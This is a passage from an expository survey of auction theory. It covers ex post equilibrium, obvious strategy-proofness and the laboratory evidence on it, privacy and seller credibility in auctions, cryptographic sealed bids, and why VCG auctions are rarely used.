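The main argument for accepting an ex post equilibrium is that a rival like Marco would be acting against his own interests if he kept his promise. Suppose each unit is worth 20 to him. When Lena cuts her demand to one unit, he clinches the other at a price of at most 1. If he keeps asking for two units, she leaves at 10, and he pays no more than 11 for both, a gain of at least 29. If he keeps his promise and cuts to one, he gains at most 20, so Lena has little reason to believe him. Rubinstein and colleagues call such strategies "crazy" for the same reason.

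Lavi and Oren also think bidders are more likely to follow an ex post equilibrium than one that depends on their beliefs about each other. A dominant strategy can require a lot of communication, so insisting on one may mean giving up the advantages of an iterative auction.

The argument is weaker when a threat costs little or the bidders will bid against each other again. U.S. West punished McLeod for free. In a market such as electricity, where the same companies bid repeatedly, a company may carry out a threat at a loss because others will remember it next time. Klemperer notes that repetition gives bidders more ways to signal and punish, and more time to learn to cooperate.

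Straightforward bidding is therefore riskier in a sale with a few large companies that know each other and see every bid than in one with many bidders who see only the price. In the first kind of sale, the auctioneer can hide the bids or collect complete valuations through proxies, but consistency rules alone won't stop bidders from reacting to each other. The ex post guarantee and VCG's guarantee also assume that bidders act alone. Parkes and Ungar point out that neither VCG nor their own method protects the seller from bidders who collude.

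## In which format do people actually bid truthfully?

When one item is for sale, people bid much closer to their true values in a rising-price auction than in a sealed second-price auction, although truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in both. In VCG, truthful bidding is best whatever the other bidders do, but a bidder who doesn't see this may still bid something else.

The usual mistake in a second-price sealed-bid auction is to bid too much. John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found this in laboratory experiments in 1987, and later experiments have had the same result. Overbidding is tempting because a higher bid improves the chance of winning and seems to cost nothing, since another bidder's bid sets the price.

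People make mistakes even without human rivals. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Cason and Plott in which people named a price for a card worth exactly two dollars, and a random price then decided whether they sold it. This is a second-price auction with one bidder. On their first try, about five people in six named a price other than two dollars.

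### What makes honesty obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a way to distinguish the two auctions. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a bidder could first depart from it, the worst outcome from following it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. An auction is obviously strategy-proof if every bidder has an obviously dominant strategy.

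Suppose Eli values an item at 8 and is considering a sealed bid of 9. If he bids 8, his worst outcome is losing and gaining nothing. If he bids 9, his best outcome is gaining 8, which happens if everyone else bids zero. Bidding truthfully is therefore not obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of bidding 9.

Eli would also have gained 8 with an honest bid in that case, and the only extra wins he gets by bidding 9 are ones where he loses money. But he has to go through his rivals' possible bids one by one to notice this.

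In the rising-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 8 doesn't need this reasoning. When the price is 5, leaving gives him nothing, while staying until 8 might earn him a profit and can't cause a loss. Once the price reaches 8, leaving still gives him nothing, while staying can't earn him a profit and might cause a loss. So at every price, the worst he can get by bidding truthfully is at least as good as the best he can get by deviating.

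Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a bidder with limited reasoning can recognize it as dominant. This bidder knows every possible outcome of each strategy but can't work out how two strategies would compare in the same circumstances.

By a second theorem, an auction is obviously strategy-proof exactly when the seller can run it by making each bidder only promises that the bidder could catch her breaking. In a sealed auction, Eli can't check whether anyone really bid the amount he pays. If the seller might invent a bid just below his, Eli should bid less than 8. In the rising-price auction, the seller could also invent rivals, but Eli would still do best to stay in until the price reaches 8.

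### Sales of more than one item

Obvious strategy-proofness is common when each bidder either wins what she wants or wins nothing. Li proves that the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms in this setting are essentially "personal-clock auctions", a family that includes the ordinary ascending auction. Li (2019), in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, later corrected a corner case of the theorem. In the simplest version, each bidder faces her own rising price and can't return after leaving. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* notes that staying until the price exceeds one's value is then obviously dominant, however the seller chooses the prices.

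Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal designed clock auctions of this kind for sales in which the VCG outcome is too hard to compute, and the US incentive auction was based on their design. The simplicity of these auctions generally reduces efficiency somewhat.

Suppose Felix wants only item A and values it at 2, Greta wants only item B and values it at 10, and Henrik wants both and values the pair at 9. The seller raises Henrik's price twice as fast as Felix's and Greta's, so that their prices always add up to his. Felix leaves when his price passes 2, and Henrik leaves when his passes 9. Greta gets B and nobody gets A, for a total value of 10 instead of the 12 possible if Felix had won A.

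The seller can't invite Felix back, because if he could still win A after leaving, he might get it for less by leaving early, and staying would no longer be obviously best. Raising the prices in another order would only create the same problem for other valuations. Before the seller can safely raise Felix's price past his value, she has to know that Henrik would pay more than Felix and Greta together, which requires first finding out how much Greta would pay.

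An efficient auction of a single item can be obviously strategy-proof, but this result doesn't generally extend to more items. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, prove that no auction of two or more items can be efficient, charge losers nothing and be obviously strategy-proof if the possible valuations include all additive ones. Additive valuations are otherwise the easiest case for a truthful auction.

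They illustrate the difficulty with a rising-price auction for a bottle of wine followed by one for a violin. A bidder values the wine at 4 and the violin at 5. When the price of the wine is 3, she should stay in. But if she stays, rivals might outbid her on both items, and if she leaves, she might get the violin for free. The best outcome of leaving is therefore better than the worst outcome of staying, even though leaving the wine auction does nothing to help her win the violin.

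Ausubel's clinching auction for identical units fails the test too. Suppose Lena values each of two units at 10, and the auctioneer hides the other bids, which makes straightforward bidding a dominant strategy. At a price of 1, she might win a unit at that price by cutting her demand to one. If she keeps asking for two, her rivals might keep bidding past 10 and leave her with nothing.

A seller who accepts less than full efficiency has more obviously strategy-proof mechanisms to choose from. Li cites results showing that when the items are substitutes and bidders' valuations are independent of one another, some such mechanism achieves at least half of the highest expected total value.

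Obvious dominance is only a rough measure of how hard an auction is. Zhang describes a game in which two players each pick a number from 0 to some maximum, and each receives her own number plus a multiple of the other's. With a maximum of 10 and a multiple of 20, picking 10 is plainly best. But it isn't obviously dominant, because picking 10 might bring only 10, while picking 9 might bring 209. A Sudoku puzzle meets the criterion however hard it is to solve, because it involves no other players. Li makes a similar concession about mathematics quizzes.

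### One item in the laboratory

The 1987 comparison had only two groups of bidders in each format. Li repeated it with 144 people, mostly students, at Ohio State University, in groups of four that stayed together. Eighteen groups played ten rounds of the sealed second-price auction, and the other eighteen played ten rounds of the clock auction. Before every round, each bidder saw how much a money prize was worth to her. In the clock auction, the screen also showed how many bidders were still in.

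Some people might do better with a clock simply because they have seen such auctions before, so Li had every group play ten more rounds of an unfamiliar variant. There, the winner has to beat the runner-up by a hidden random amount of up to $3 and pays the runner-up's bid plus that amount.

The table shows the average distance, in dollars, between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. This is how far the final price was from the price truthful bidding would have produced, apart from the random amount in the variant.

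| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 to 5 | 8.04 | 3.19 |
| Standard | 6 to 10 | 4.99 | 1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 6 to 10 | 3.69 | 1.29 |

The typical error in the early sealed auctions was about $8, twice what the winner would gain on average under truthful bidding. Experience helped in the standard sealed auction but did not close the gap with the clock auction. The clock auction was 31 percentage points more likely to end within $2 of the right price.

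These two auctions differ in several ways. In the clock auction, people decide price by price, watch the price rise, and see when rivals leave. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), whose experiment Zhang reviews, separated these features by adding intermediate formats. In one, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise, with each bid serving as an automatic exit price. This is still a sealed auction, and it isn't obviously strategy-proof. In another, people bid live on a clock that didn't show when rivals left. Each format had about 70 participants.

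Replaying the sealed bids on a clock removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and the full clock auction. Letting people bid live removed another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing when rivals left removed almost 40%, although a bidder who knows her own value doesn't need this information. Under Li's theory, live bidding should have had the largest effect, because it is the only one of the three changes that makes truthful bidding obviously dominant.

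The replay mainly reduced overbidding. In the plain sealed auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than one euro. That share stayed below 20% in every format with a clock.

Zhang's explanation, which doesn't depend on obvious strategy-proofness, is that a clock leads people to compare each bid with the next one up. If Eli is deciding whether to leave at 8 or one step later, the choice matters only if his last rival leaves at 8, so he only has to ask whether he wants the item at that price. Someone who writes down a single number may never make this comparison. But the results also fit the simpler explanation that people learn from seeing how their bids turn out. The replay did not help in the first round, before anyone had seen it, and it caught up with live bidding about a round later.

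Other experiments don't settle which feature matters. Zhang also reviews work by Bó and Hakimov on people choosing objects in turn. When people picked from a menu but might later lose their pick, 75% chose truthfully, against 72% when they submitted ranked lists. When a pick was final, which makes honesty obviously dominant, the share rose to 98%. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026) tested an obviously strategy-proof procedure for rationing a good and found that people made more choices consistent with the dominant strategy, but the intended division did not occur more often.

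Experience narrows the gap between sealed and clock auctions. In the experiment with the replayed clock, errors in the two formats no longer differed significantly in the last four of twenty rounds, but in Li's experiment they differed to the end. Harstad found that people bid somewhat better in a sealed auction after practising on a clock. A seller could therefore keep sealed bids and still get some of the clock's advantage by holding practice rounds or showing bidders how each bid fared.

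*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares sealed-bid and clock auctions with language models as bidders and reports that the formats rank in the same order as they do with people.

### Explaining the rule instead of changing the auction

An easier remedy would be to describe the sealed auction so that its incentives are easier to see. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, propose telling each bidder her menu, the set of outcomes that the other bids leave open to her. The auctioneer then gives her the outcome on the menu that her report ranks highest. Her report can't change the menu, so she does best by reporting truthfully.

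The VCG mechanism suits this kind of description. In the sale of items A and B to Dana and Eli, Eli's reports mean that Dana can have A for 2, B for 3 or the pair for 7. She values these options at 6, 3 and 8, so she would gain 4, 0 or 1, and an honest report gets her A, the option with the largest gain. Described this way, VCG offers Dana prices that she can't affect, although she has to report her values before she sees the prices.

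Gonczarowski and his co-authors tested the idea with 200 people recruited online. Each bid in ten second-price auctions against four randomly generated bids. Half read the usual rule, that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The others read a "menu" description, which said that the highest bid from the other players would be their "price to win", and that they would win at that price if they bid more. People bid within ten cents of their value 37% of the time with the usual wording and 34% of the time with the menu wording. Only about one person in eight bid that close to their value in all ten auctions.

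The same menu wording raised truthful voting from 70% to 80% in a three-person vote in which the middle vote wins. In the auction, it may have confused some readers, since 18 people in that group mistakenly thought they would pay their own bid, compared with 8 in the other group. The researchers also suggest that the two auction descriptions may be too similar for the difference to matter.

It is harder to explain how prices are set when there are several items. If bidders' values add up across items, the auctioneer can go through the items one by one and note the highest rival bid for each. If each bidder wants only one item, Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that any such item-by-item explanation must keep track of an amount of information that grows with the square of the number of items.

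Understanding the rules may not be enough to make people truthful. In a later experiment on a procedure that matches applicants to institutions, many people could learn to calculate the results without realizing that honesty was their best strategy (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues 2024, *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*). A menu description conveyed this significantly better than the alternatives, but on average it changed behavior only slightly.

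### Several units and bundles

When several identical units are for sale, people have bid most truthfully in a version of Ausubel's clinching auction that lacks a dominant strategy. Zhang reports that Kagel and Levin (2009) compared the sealed auction with two versions of the clinching auction, one that announced when rivals dropped out and one that didn't. All three charge VCG payments if people bid truthfully. Bidding was significantly closer to the truth with the announcements than in either of the other auctions.

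The theory does not easily explain this result, because the announcements remove the dominant strategy by letting a rival like Marco react to Lena's demand. In the laboratory, people seem to have gained more from watching others drop out than they lost to such threats. Companies that know one another and bid for billions may be better at making threats, so the result may not carry over to them.

The clock in Ausubel's auction may also help bidders less than the clock in a single-item auction, because at each price a bidder has to say how many units she wants, which combines several decisions. Zhang proposes a version in which bidders decide on one unit at a time, starting with the last, but has not yet tested it in an experiment.

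When everyone pays the same final price per unit, a clock auction can make bids less truthful than sealed bids would be. In an experiment published in 2001, Kagel and Levin had people who wanted two units bid against computer rivals that each bid for one. People asked for less than they wanted in both the sealed-bid and clock formats, but on the clock they came closer to the theoretical best strategy, which is to hold back, as Gina did. Watching the price rise seems to help people find the most profitable strategy, so it produces truthful bids only if the payment rule rewards them.

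Demand reduction also appears outside the laboratory. In sealed auctions reported in 2000, John List and David Lucking-Reiley sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards to collectors, offering two copies of a card to two bidders at a time. Collectors bid less for the second copy when both copies sold at one price than under VCG payments. They bid more for the first copy, which theory did not predict.

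For bundles, unlike single items, the evidence favors the sealed auction. Yan Chen and Kan Takeuchi (2010) compared a sealed VCG auction with iBundle Extend & Adjust, in which personal bundle prices rise and winners receive a discount at the end. Most people in the sealed auction bid their true values or less, instead of overbidding as they do for a single item. The sealed auction also produced higher total value and more revenue. One possible reason is that bidding in iBundle Extend & Adjust is much harder than in a simple clock auction, since people have to follow prices for many bundles, and those are not the prices they will pay.

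A seller of thirty items can't learn much from this research. The one-item results come from groups of four or five bidders, and in the sports-card sales two people competed for two copies. No one had to choose among a billion bundles, so the experiments don't show how people bid when there are too many bundles to report a value for each in a sealed bid.

In nearly all the laboratory experiments, the experimenters also told participants what the prize was worth to them. Parkes considers the main advantage of iterative auctions to be that they reduce the effort bidders spend working out their valuations. Participants had no such effort to save, so these experiments may understate how well iterative auctions would do against sealed-bid ones.

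## Who learns what, and what does privacy cost?

The auctioneer and rival bidders can both learn something about a bidder's values from an auction, and either can use it against her later. *Approximate Privacy* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira, 2009) gives the example of a bidder who values a headset at $6 and wins it for $3 in a sealed second-price auction. The auctioneer now knows that she values it at $6 and could set a minimum price of $5 the next time she wants a headset. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) reports that the state of Texas accused Google of similarly using advertisers' past bids to set a separate minimum price for each of them in its advertising auctions.

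When the auctioneer will deal with the same bidders again, privacy from the auctioneer may matter most. Gao and Tang suggest that in a one-off sale, such as a procurement contract, a company may worry more about what its rivals learn.

### What the sealed auction and the clock disclose

Suppose a single item is worth 10 to Dana, 8 to Eli and 6 to Finn. In a sealed second-price auction, the auctioneer learns all three values. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer learns Eli's and Finn's values, but only that Dana's is at least 8. The bidders learn the same in both auctions. Dana learns from her payment that the highest rival value is 8, while Eli and Finn learn only that somebody values the item more than they do.

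Gao and Tang conclude that the ascending auction is better for privacy because it reveals strictly less to the auctioneer and no more to anyone else.

Their comparison assumes that each bidder answers the auctioneer privately and can't tell how long the auction continued after she left. This doesn't hold in a saleroom, where everybody sees Finn leave at 6.

An auction is on the Privacy Frontier if no other procedure with the same winners and payments discloses less to someone without disclosing more to someone else. The ascending auction is on this frontier, but the sealed second-price auction isn't. The frontier contains many procedures because hiding more from the auctioneer usually means showing more to the bidders.

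Suppose Dana's value is 10 and the auctioneer wants to know whether Finn's is 6 or 7. If Eli's value is 5, Finn's value sets the price, so the auctioneer has to find out. If Eli's value is 8, Finn's answer makes no difference. Finn loses and pays nothing in both cases. If the auctioneer always asks him, she sometimes learns something she didn't need. If she asks only when it matters, Finn can tell from not being asked that someone else is setting the price.

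Gao and Tang prove that this conflict arises under any rule, in auctions or elsewhere, where a person's answer matters in one situation but not in another and she can't tell from her own outcome which situation she is in. Their proof covers procedures in which the auctioneer talks to one bidder at a time and which use no random choices, encryption or intermediary.

When the winner pays her own bid, the conflict leaves the seller with a choice. In a sealed-bid auction, the seller sees every bid and the losers learn only that they lost. In an auction where the price falls until somebody accepts it, the seller learns only the winning bid, but the losers see where the price stopped. Both formats are on the frontier. Another procedure on the frontier protects one chosen bidder from both the seller and the other bidders. The seller takes sealed bids from everyone else, then privately offers the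 chosen bidder a falling price, with the highest sealed bid as a secret minimum.

### Learning only what the outcome requires

Haupt and Hitzig give an exact definition of what the auctioneer doesn't need to know. Write $\phi(v_i, v_{-i})$ for the outcome, meaning the winner and all the payments, when bidder $i$ has value $v_i$ and the others have values $v_{-i}$. The auction commits a contextual privacy violation against bidder $i$ if the auctioneer can tell her value $v_i$ from some other value $v_i'$ even though

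$$\phi(v_i, v_{-i}) = \phi(v_i', v_{-i}).$$

The sealed second-price auction violates Dana's privacy in this sense, because the auctioneer can tell a bid of 10 from a bid of 9 even though both lead to the same outcome. It also violates Finn's privacy.

With only two bidders, the ascending auction causes no privacy violations. The auctioneer learns only the loser's value, which is the price, and that the winner's value is at least as high. Brandt and Sandholm proved in *(Im)Possibility of Unconditionally Privacy-Preserving Auctions* that the two-bidder auction is therefore perfectly private, and Feigenbaum and colleagues credit them with showing that it is essentially the only perfectly private procedure for the second-price rule.

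The reason is that the auctioneer can be sure of needing the answer to the first question only if it asks whether a bidder's value is the lowest possible one. Suppose the auctioneer instead began by asking Dana whether her value is above 5. If Eli's value is zero, Dana wins and pays nothing whatever she says, so the auctioneer didn't need her answer. If the bidder's value isn't the lowest possible, the same argument applies to the next lowest value, and so on until somebody leaves.

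The clock provides this privacy but needs much more communication than sealed bids. If each value takes $k = 10$ bits to write down, two sealed bids take 20 bits, while the clock may need roughly 2,000 yes-or-no answers.

Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore ask how much privacy a faster procedure can preserve. In a bisection auction, the auctioneer asks both bidders whether their values are in the upper half of the range, and keeps halving the range until their answers differ. She then knows who wins, and continues halving to find the loser's value.

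Their measure takes the number of pairs of values that an observer couldn't tell apart if she knew only the outcome, and divides it by the number she still can't tell apart after watching the procedure. A perfectly private procedure scores 1. If there are $2^k$ possible values, all equally likely, the bisection auction scores $k/2 + 1$ on average. For 1,024 possible values, that average is 6, compared with about 683 for sealed bids.

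Some pairs of values have much worse scores than the average. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that any auction that keeps splitting the range in a fixed proportion has a worst-case score of at least $2^{k/2}$, which is 32 here.

### Three or more bidders

With three bidders, no procedure of this kind avoids all violations. Suppose Dana's value is 10 and Eli and Finn both have a value of 8. If only one of Eli and Finn had a value of 6 instead, the price would still be 8 because of the other. But if both had a value of 6, the price would be 6, so the auctioneer has to ask at least one of them. Whichever she asks first, the answer doesn't affect the outcome, so learning it is a violation.

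Haupt and Hitzig prove that this happens whenever some group of people could change the outcome together but none of them could change it alone. Their theorem covers any collective choice, provided the auctioneer questions people one at a time and remembers their answers. For example, the same thing happens when three people vote yes or no and all vote the same way.

Brandt and Sandholm had already proved the impossibility for bidders who exchange messages among themselves without an auctioneer. It holds even if only the winner learns the price. They also proved that, in this setting, no procedure can treat all losers alike and hide even one losing bid. Their result extends to several identical items if each bidder wants only one.

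They did find a procedure that hides the winner's value and reveals the losing values without revealing whose they are. The price rises, and at each step the bidders jointly count how many of them have reached their limit. Each bidder writes down 1 if she has and 0 if she hasn't, splits that number into random parts and sends one part to each of the others. Everyone then announces the sum of the parts she holds. The announced sums add up to the count, but nobody can tell who wrote which number.

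Since some privacy violation is unavoidable, the auctioneer has to choose whom to protect. Haupt and Hitzig find that the best procedures put off questioning the protected bidders for as long as possible. Their "ascending-join" auction starts with only two bidders and a rising price. When one of them leaves, the next bidder joins at the current price. If Dana and Eli start and Eli leaves at 8, the auctioneer asks Finn only whether his value is above 8, and never learns that it is 6.

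Another design lowers the price until a second bidder accepts it. The first to accept wins and pays the price at which the second accepted. This protects the losers' privacy but not the winner's. In *Supplemental Appendix*, Haupt and Hitzig refine this design by questioning bidders in a fixed order, which also protects a winner whose turn comes late enough.

| Procedure | What the auctioneer learns about Dana | About Eli | About Finn | What Finn learns |
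|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | 10 | 8 | 6 | Someone's value is higher than his |
| Ascending | At least 8 | 8 | 6 | Someone's value is higher than his |
| Ascending-join, Finn last | At least 8 | 8 | At most 8 | The price is 8 |
| Falling price | 10 | 8 | At most 8 | The price is 8 |

The last column shows the conflict between the two audiences again. The auctioneer learns less about Finn in the last two procedures, but Finn learns the price, which he doesn't learn in the first two. Gao and Tang therefore regard ascending-join as a different choice of whom to protect, rather than an improvement on the ordinary ascending auction.

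Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in both of Haupt and Hitzig's designs, and it is obviously dominant in ascending-join. The designs also work for several identical items if each bidder wants only one.

### How far the winner's protection extends

Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal call the protection that the ascending auction gives Dana "unconditional winner privacy". In a 2020 paper on clock auctions, they wrote that it may ease winners' worries about misuse of their information and encourage bids from people who find it costly to work out an exact value. It also spares the auctioneer from revealing winners' windfalls, which can be politically sensitive. When New Zealand's government sold spectrum by second-price auction, the bids showed how much more a winner had been willing to pay than it did pay, and the public criticized the government.

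Clock auctions like Milgrom and Segal's can sell many items while protecting winners' privacy, but they don't in general produce the VCG outcome. When bidders want bundles and the auctioneer needs VCG payments, winners can lose that privacy. In the sale to Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe, the auctioneer had to learn Yasmin's full value of 40 to set Xavier's payment, which was zero but would have been 1 if her value had been 39.

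Yasmin's exact value affects the outcome, so learning it isn't a contextual privacy violation. No procedure that charges the VCG payments could have hidden it from an auctioneer who computes the payments herself. The definition limits only what the auctioneer learns beyond the outcome, and with bundles, determining the VCG outcome may itself require the winners' values.

### When reports have a later use

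The proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in VCG assumes that a bidder cares only about the bundle she wins and what she pays, and that nobody uses her report afterwards. In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (1990), Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn argued that companies can't rely on this. The winner of an oil lease still has to negotiate with drilling contractors and rig owners. If they know what the lease is worth to the company, they know how much it can afford to pay them.

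Suppose the lease is worth 100 to the company, the highest rival bid is 10, and the contractors later capture half of the difference between the company's report and the price. If the company reports 100, it gains 90 in the auction and then loses 45 to the contractors, keeping 45. If it reports 11, it still wins at a price of 10 but loses only 0.50 to the contractors, keeping 89.50.

In general, let the company's value be $v$, its report $b$, the price $p$, and the share that others capture $s$. If it wins, it keeps

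$$v - p - s(b - p) = v - \big[(1-s)\,p + s\,b\big].$$

The term in brackets is the effective price of the lease. When $s$ is zero, this is the second-price rule. When $s$ is one, the winner in effect pays her own bid. When $s$ is one half, she pays the average of her bid and the next highest. Whenever $s$ is above zero, a bidder has to guess how low she can bid and still win, which Vickrey's rule was meant to make unnecessary.

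In Vickrey's example with two rivals, a bidder who pays her own bid should bid two thirds of her value. If others capture half of the gap between her revealed bid and the price in a second-price auction, the same calculation implies that she should bid four fifths of her value.

This assumes that the contractors take each report as the bidder's true value. If they know that every bidder reports four fifths of her value, they can multiply each report by 5/4 to recover it. Bidders would then have to lower their reports further or less predictably to hide their values, and the simple calculation would no longer apply.

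A clock auction solves this problem for the winner of a single item. If the price stops at 10, the auctioneer learns only that the company would have paid at least that much. With no report of the company's value, the contractors can't take advantage of it unless they can guess it some other way, so the company can otherwise bid straightforwardly and keep the whole 90.

The clock does not protect the losers' privacy, because it records their values. If Eli expects the auctioneer to use his exit at 8 to set his minimum price next time, he may want to leave at 7. He then gives up only the chance of winning at a price between 7 and 8. Ascending-join would protect him if he came late in the order. A falling price would also protect him, unless he set the sale price himself.

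In a clock auction with bundles, even a winner can have a reason to stop bidding early. Suppose others will capture half of any gap Yasmin reveals between her final bid and what she pays. If she bids until her price reaches her full value of 40, she gets B for 20 and reveals a gap of 20, so she keeps 20 − 10 = 10. If she stops at 30, she still gets B for 20 but reveals a gap of only 10, so she keeps 20 − 5 = 15. Xavier then pays 10 instead of nothing.

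Gao and Tang rank procedures by what the participants would learn if everyone bid as intended, and they don't model how concern about privacy changes the bids. What rivals learn can also affect incentives. Gao and Tang cite a 2018 model of repeated auctions by Dirk Bergemann and Johannes Hörner, in which disclosing as little as possible leads to an efficient equilibrium, while disclosing more also allows an inefficient one with low revenue.

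### The seller's own honesty

So far we have assumed that the auctioneer follows her own rules. A seller who runs the auction herself may prefer to break them, and what she knows about the bidders affects whether she can.

In a sealed second-price auction, the seller can raise the price the winner pays by inventing a bid just below the winner's. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the seller can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. In *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020), they show that an auction can be any two of sealed, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three.

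The sealed second-price auction is strategy-proof but not credible. The sealed first-price auction is credible but not strategy-proof. It is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer can't misstate the price to her. The ascending auction is strategy-proof and credible but takes many rounds.

A seller can cheat in an ascending auction only by pretending that a rival is still bidding. She risks losing the sale, because she doesn't know when the last bidder will leave. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, and the last real rival drops out at 12. If the seller invents a rival and asks for 0.10 more, she gains at most 0.10. But the remaining bidder has a 1 in 80 chance of leaving, so she loses 0.15 on average from missed sales at 12.

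Below a price of 10, however, inventing a rival bidder is profitable for the seller. The ascending auction is therefore credible only if the seller openly sets the minimum price that earns her the most, which is 10 in this example. Akbarpour and Li's trilemma concerns single-item auctions that maximize the seller's expected revenue.

Hiding the winner's value from the seller helps to keep her honest, because she can't safely raise the price without knowing it. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026) prove in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* that hiding the losers' values makes it harder to keep her honest. Their privacy condition is only that the seller doesn't learn how far a losing value lies below the price. This condition is much weaker than full contextual privacy, and an auction with a falling price satisfies it.

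In their example, three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1, and 100 is the highest value possible. The seller privately asks each bidder whether their value is at least 100, then 99, and so on. Bidder 1 accepts at once and bidder 2 accepts at 10, so the seller never finds out that bidder 3's value is 1. Bidder 1 should pay 10. But the seller learned bidder 1's value before she learned the price, and she can charge bidder 1 the full 100 by claiming that a rival also accepted at 100. The losers pay nothing and get the messages they expected, so nobody notices.

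If the price rises instead, the seller never learns about the 100. She does learn bidder 3's value, because bidder 3 accepts at 1 and refuses at 2, even though a value of 2 would have led to the same outcome.

The theorem covers any procedure in which the seller questions bidders privately and doesn't choose at random, as long as there are at least three bidders and three possible values. No such procedure for the second-price rule can both hide the low losing values and prevent the seller from gaining undetectably.

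The proof considers the first question whose answer gives the seller any information. Suppose she asks Finn this question. For all she knows, two of his rivals have the highest possible value. Finn would then lose at any lower value, and the price would be the same, so she isn't allowed to distinguish between his lower values. Her question can therefore reveal only whether he has the highest possible value. If he does, she can work out all his later answers herself while she questions the others. If he wins, she sends him the messages he would have received if the price had been as high as possible, and charges him that price.

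Having the highest possible value is rare when many values are possible, so this particular trick might seldom pay. With a falling price, however, the seller can do the same to every winner. If $n$ bidders have values drawn evenly from a range of width $W$, and the price steps are very small, her average gain is

$$\frac{W}{n+1}.$$

With three bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, an honest second-price auction brings in 50 on average. An auctioneer who cheats by charging the winner's full value raises that average by 25, or half. She can do this because the bidders expected to pay less and so bid truthfully.

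Nakamura and Okamoto also show that when values are whole numbers, a credible auction can fully protect the low values of at most two bidders, however many take part. Their credible version of the ascending auction protects the winner, but the seller must always sell the item, tell each bidder the earlier answers along with every question, and ask in a particular order.

The seller can regain credibility with a falling price if she has to tell everyone the final price and who set it. She then can't claim that bidder 2 accepted at 100, because bidder 2 would know that he didn't. The losers below the price still don't reveal their values to the seller, but every rival now learns the value of the bidder who set the price. These results concern the sale of one item, and Nakamura and Okamoto leave open what happens when the seller can randomize.

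### Sealed bids that nobody can read

All of these conflicts depend on the auctioneer remembering every answer she hears. Cryptography can avoid this by letting computers work out the winners and payments from encrypted bids. If this works in a sealed VCG auction, rivals can't react to bids they don't see, contractors have no report to use, and the seller can't invent a price if the bidders can check the calculation. But the bidder still has to work out a value for every bundle she might win.

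Moni Naor, Benny Pinkas and Reuben Sumner proposed such a design in 1999, for second-price auctions and mechanisms like VCG more generally. They added a second party, the "auction issuer", who writes a scrambled program for computing the outcome. The auctioneer runs the program on the encrypted bids. Neither party can read the bids alone, but they could read everything if they worked together. The bidders can verify the result.

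Danish sugar beet farmers used a similar idea in 2008 to trade the right to deliver beets to the country's sugar producer. The auction split each bid among three computers, run by the producer, the growers' association and a research project, which jointly calculated the price at which supply equalled demand. Haupt and Hitzig note that the designers, in a later account, wondered whether they had needed such elaborate protection. Because the auction used a single market-clearing price instead of VCG payments, a farmer large enough to move the price could still have gained by misstating his demand, despite the encryption.

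Brandt proposed removing the outside parties by having the bidders compute the outcome themselves. In his protocol for a second-price auction, all the other bidders would have to work together to uncover one bidder's secrets. *Brandt's Fully Private Auction Protocol Revisited* (2012) found that, depending on how the bidders prove that they are following the rules, a dishonest bidder can manipulate the public data so that the seller can deduce everybody's bids.

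Some recent designs offer less secrecy in exchange for speed. *PASTRAMI* (Król, Sonnino and colleagues, 2020) describes an auction for many items, such as storage space on other people's computers, that charges Vickrey-style prices. It hides the bids only until bidding closes. Everyone can then see the amounts and check the result, but nobody can tell who made which bid. In a test with 10,000 buyers and 100 storage providers, an ordinary laptop found the allocation in less than eight seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. Computing on bids that stay encrypted would take far longer, and Król and colleagues note that only a small number of parties can do it, so everyone else has to trust them.

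Each of these designs replaces trust in one auctioneer with other assumptions. In PASTRAMI, a group of authorities issues the anonymous credentials that bidders need, and more than half of the authorities must be honest. If too many collude, they can forge credentials or halt the auction, though they can't match bids to bidders. Other designs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, and Gao and Tang note that quantum computers may undermine it.

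Protocols that avoid such assumptions usually need a fixed share of the participants to follow the rules even when they would gain by breaking them. Feigenbaum and colleagues object that this contradicts auction theory's premise that people break the rules when they gain by it.

Bidders also have to trust the protection, and most can't check it themselves. Haupt and Hitzig cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's statement that their messages are end-to-end encrypted. A bidder who doubts that her report will stay secret has the same reason to report 11 instead of 100 as one who knows it won't.

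## What do real auctions give up, and why is VCG itself rarely used?

Sellers rarely use VCG, mainly because it can charge winners almost nothing when some bidders want items only as a set. Another reason is the effort of valuing every bundle, but Ausubel and Milgrom point out that this can't be the whole explanation, since Chile has bought school milk and London has bought bus services through auctions with bids on bundles, and neither used VCG.

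### Two licences for nothing

In one example, a government sells two spectrum licences. A national company would pay $2 billion for the pair but has no use for just one. Two regional companies each want one licence and value it at $2 billion. VCG gives each regional company a licence, for a total value of $4 billion.

Without the first regional company, the other two companies could get a total value of at most $2 billion from the licences. They also get $2 billion when it takes part, because the second regional company wins a licence worth that much to it. The first company therefore pays 2 − 2 = $0, and so does the second. If the government had sold the licences as a single lot, all three companies would have been willing to pay $2 billion for it.

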